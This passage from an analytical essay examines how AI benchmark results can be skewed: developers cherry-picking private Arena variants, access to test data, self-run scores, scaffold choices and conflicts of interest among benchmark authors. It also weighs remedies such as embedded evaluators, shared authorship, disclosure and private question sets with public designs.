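*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies still gained an advantage by choosing which scores to publish. The Arena let developers test unreleased models under false names and did not require them to publish the scores of models they chose not to release. In the three months before Llama 4's release in 2025, Meta tested 27 private variants and Google tested ten. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they disclosed this.

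Even if 27 variants are equally good, their scores will differ, because each depends on which users voted and what they asked. If this noise is normally distributed, the highest score will on average be two standard deviations above the true level. The developer can publish that score honestly and still mislead readers, who don't know about the other 26.

The size of the effect in points depends on the noise. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, from LMArena, the company that runs the Arena, puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. The noise was larger in an experiment by Singh and colleagues, who entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. If their error margins are the usual 95% ones, the standard deviation was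 about 11 points.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess of the best, in standard deviations | In points, with LMArena's noise | In points, with the noise in the experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 4 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 25 |

Singh and colleagues' own simulation gave larger gains, though their paper reports them inconsistently (about 100 points from ten variants in one place, about 50 from 20 in another). LMArena objected that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose standard deviation the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. This is a good objection because the standard deviation determines the size of the simulated gain. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require a standard deviation of about 65 points.

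The Arena's operators also argued that the error soon disappears. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on their side of the dispute, explains that the Arena keeps collecting votes on a model after its release, and that these new votes played no part in choosing which variant to release. Given the noise in LMArena's scores, the score of the best of 27 variants would be about 12 points too high after 2,000 votes. Another 2,000 fresh votes would roughly halve the error, and 20,000 would reduce it to about one point. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. This helps, but a company gets most of its publicity on launch day, before those votes have come in.

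Fresh votes don't remove real differences between the variants. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1,097 and 1,059, a wider gap than chance would usually produce. LMArena considers choosing among variants harmless, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The Arena does help with that if "best" means what its voters prefer, but a developer that tries 27 variants can pick the one that suits those voters even if another would be more useful to customers. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the Arena's first reply did not address cherry-picking, and added that hiding the other scores deprives readers of useful information about a developer.

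The two sides also disagree about whether every developer had the same chance to submit several variants. LMArena says its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many variants as the system can handle. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers had known they could do this.

Developers also received the questions, because the Arena usually has to send a user's prompt to a company to get an answer from its model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the Arena's test data and Google 19.2%. When they trained a model on different mixtures of data, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model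 as its judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the Arena itself. The result still suggests that a developer can learn a lot about a test from questions it didn't write.

Singh and colleagues proposed that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. Testing three equally good variants instead of 27 would reduce the expected excess from 2 standard deviations to 0.85. If the Arena also published all three scores, readers could correct for the remaining excess.

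### Evaluators inside the companies

By late 2026 the leading developers were giving some outsiders much closer access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff members would have access similar to an employee's. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

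OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication, so it has some influence over what readers learn and when.

Even narrow redactions can remove the most important evidence. In November, METR published an estimate, based on internal data, of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Readers could see METR's conclusion but had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

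These groups mainly assess particular systems and companies rather than write benchmarks for the rest of the field, though METR writes some and worked with Epoch on a software-engineering benchmark in 2025. Their access could let them find out whether a developer trained on a test or hid its worst results. It would do less about author bias, because a staff member who knows every detail of a model may still have no say in which benchmark questions the company writes.

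### Do developers' own test runs inflate the scores?

If developers often exaggerated their results when they ran a test, having outsiders run it might matter more than having outsiders write it. Epoch AI checked for exaggeration on GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions, by comparing published scores with its own runs for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference |
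| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Seven scores published by developers were on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's own. For an eighth comparison, Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch concludes that systematic exaggeration is rare.

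Epoch's significance test is lenient. Its standard errors, between 2 and 3.2 points, seem to mostly reflect which 198 questions happened to be included in GPQA Diamond. Both scores in each row used those same questions, so much of that variation cancels out when the scores are compared. A developer could add a point or two to its own score every time without the test detecting it. Still, that is a small gain, about the size of the effect Yuan and colleagues found when language models chose a test's questions.

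Larger discrepancies also occur. In 2024 Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in settings but couldn't find the exact cause, because evaluators often don't publish their settings.

How the test is run matters much more when the model works as an agent. An agent needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and instructions and carries out its actions. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold can move results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Technical failures can also affect scores. OpenAI ran only 477 of the benchmark's 500 problems when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. If a model solved 70% of the 477 and would have failed all the others, its full score would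 be about 67%.

An independent operator can't simply remove these effects, because it also has to choose a scaffold. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models, and leading commercial products such as Claude Code for finding out how much a model can do. A company's model may do worse with the standard scaffold than with the product built around that model. How a test is run seems to be a small problem for simple multiple-choice tests, but for agents, the choice of scaffold can easily affect scores more than a mild bias in the choice of tasks.

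### Letting competitors write the items together

The SAT Competition ranks SAT solvers, which are programs that work out whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Engineers use these programs for tasks such as checking the design of computer chips.

Since 2017 the competition's rules have required each team in the main track to submit 20 new problems. At least ten must be problems that MiniSat, a simple older solver, cannot solve within a minute but the team's own solver can solve within an hour. The organisers then select the test set from these and other problems, and limit how many come from any one family of similar problems.

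The lower limit stops a team from meeting its quota with trivial problems. The upper limit keeps out unsolvable ones, but the filtering favours the team's own solver. In the earlier example, system A solves 90% of X problems and 30% of Y problems, and B does the reverse. If A's developer starts with equal numbers of each and keeps only what A can solve, three-quarters of the remaining problems will be X problems. A will solve all of the remaining problems and B about 45%.

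Because every team has to contribute, these advantages should largely cancel out, as in the earlier example of ten research groups. A competition that invited contributions without requiring them would favour the teams with time to make them.

VNN-COMP, a competition for programs that prove whether a neural network behaves as specified, lets both entrants and outsiders propose benchmarks, each a collection of networks and properties to check. The organisers draw a random number late in the process to determine the exact test cases, so entrants can't pick the ones their programs handle best. The best program on each benchmark gets 100 points and the others get a proportion of that, so a benchmark with thousands of cases counts no more than a small one. But an entrant can still propose a type of network that its rivals' programs don't support. If only one program could handle one of ten benchmarks,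 it would gain 100 points over its rivals on that benchmark, or an average of ten points per benchmark.

MLPerf measures how fast hardware and software can train or run AI models. MLCommons, the consortium that runs it, includes makers of the chips being tested, and its members agree on the tasks and rules. In the "closed" division everyone has to use an equivalent model, while the "open" division allows more changes. Competitors can examine and challenge one another's submissions before publication, and MLCommons publishes the code.

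Rivals are well placed to catch a company that breaks such rules, but they are less likely to object to a task that suits all the large members. Companies also choose which tests to enter and can withdraw a result before publication, so the published table may omit their weakest results. MLPerf also has the advantage that its members largely agree on what they are measuring, even if chip makers dispute how to time a task. Developers of language models may not agree on what counts as reasoning.

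### How much shared authorship helps

Suppose five developers each write a fifth of a test. System B scores 61% on every developer's items. System A is slightly worse and scores 60% on the other four developers' items, but it scores 70% on the items its own developer wrote.

| Items written by | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's developer | 70% | 61% |
| B's developer | 60% | 61% |
| The other three developers | 60% | 61% |
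| All five | 62% | 61% |

If A's developer had written the whole test, A would have led by nine points. With five contributors, A's ten-point advantage adds only two points to its total, which still puts it ahead of a better system, but by just one point. If all five had the same advantage on their own items, it would cancel out among them, but a sixth company that had written no items would be two points worse off than each of the five.

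When scores are broken down by item author, as SemVerBench's were for questions written by different families of models, readers can compare A with B without the items from either developer. On the remaining three-fifths of the test, B leads by one point. The exclusion also removes items that A's developer chose because B fails them. But if the test has 500 items, only 300 remain, which increases the noise by about 29%.

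Readers would find it harder to prove that A's developer had slanted its items. If the developer wrote 100 of the 500 items, the difference between A's score on those items and its score on the rest would have a standard error of about 5.5 points, so a real ten-point advantage would often not be statistically significant. Organisers could combine several years' results if the same companies kept contributing.

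No breakdown can reveal a bias that all contributors share. Most leading SAT solvers use versions of the same search method. If they all need more than an hour for a certain type of problem, no team can count a problem of that type among its ten suitable ones, even if a new kind of solver could handle it in seconds. Five makers of language models could likewise agree to test only mostly digital occupations, as OpenAI did with GDPval.

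### What disclosure can do

Disclosure costs much less than hiring new authors, but its usefulness depends on what it covers. In the FrontierMath case, disclosing that OpenAI had paid for the problems told readers which company might have an advantage. Readers also needed to know that OpenAI could read most of the solutions, which a line naming the sponsor would not have told them. Even then, they could look for an effect on scores only after Epoch had published separate results for the held-out problems.

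It also matters when the funder is disclosed. A mathematician who finds out after handing over a problem can no longer refuse to write it, and people who read news of a record score before the disclosure may never see the correction.

Useful disclosure would therefore cover who paid, who wrote each group of items, which models the author used to filter them, and who could read the answers before the test. It would also say how many versions of each model the developer tried. A company can disclose all of this without revealing any questions, but it has little reason to unless customers or the organisers insist.

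### Private questions and a public design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. The content is the questions, the answer key, and the rules for marking answers and combining the marks into a score. The design is the definition of the ability being tested and the evidence that the test measures it.

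One proposed model is the SAT, the American university entrance test. The College Board keeps its current questions secret but publishes specifications of what the test covers and studies of how well scores predict university grades. In AI, NIST's face recognition tests come close to this. NIST withholds the images from the companies it tests, in many cases even after the test, but publishes its protocols and detailed results. It has no product of its own to promote, and had none when it ran the early speech evaluations.

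The case for secrecy also draws on economic theory. In one model that Truong and colleagues describe, an employer rewards a worker on several measures but doesn't reveal the weight of each. A worker who dislikes risk will put effort into all of them instead of concentrating on the one with the most weight. A developer that doesn't know how a benchmark's tasks are weighted has a similar reason to improve its system more broadly.

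Keeping a benchmark's scoring weights secret is a problem when its author has a conflict of interest. On one of Google's tests of factual accuracy, a Google model ranked first, but a different scoring rule would have given OpenAI's models the top three places. If Google had kept the rule secret, nobody outside the company could have found this out. So an author with a competing product should publish its scoring rules even if it hides the questions. The argument for secret weights is stronger for an author like NIST, which has no competing product.

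The proposal, like the examining board that Cheng and colleagues suggested, could also allow slanted questions, because readers can't check whether the hidden questions suit one system. Truong and colleagues recognise a related danger in companies that both write tests and sell services to developers. Scale AI runs leaderboards with secret questions and also supplies training data. Its clients might do well because the training data and the test follow similar patterns, even if no client sees a question in advance. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) groups Scale AI's leaderboards with Chatbot Arena as private evaluation, because each hides part of the process from the public.

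Secret questions don't stay secret for long, because an evaluator testing a model that runs only on its developer's computers has to send the developer every question. Truong and colleagues recommend replacing questions regularly and limiting how often a model is tested on the same ones. This protects a test better than the developer's promise not to look at the logs, but somebody has to keep paying for new questions.

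A private test is also unfair if only one competitor can read it. OpenAI, for example, can read most of FrontierMath. A fully public test would be fairer in this respect for comparing OpenAI with Google, since both companies could train on it.

In January 2026 NIST released a draft guide, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. It launched a testing programme in July. If some of the people who contribute items to that programme also work for developers, NIST could publish separate scores for each contributor's items without releasing any questions.
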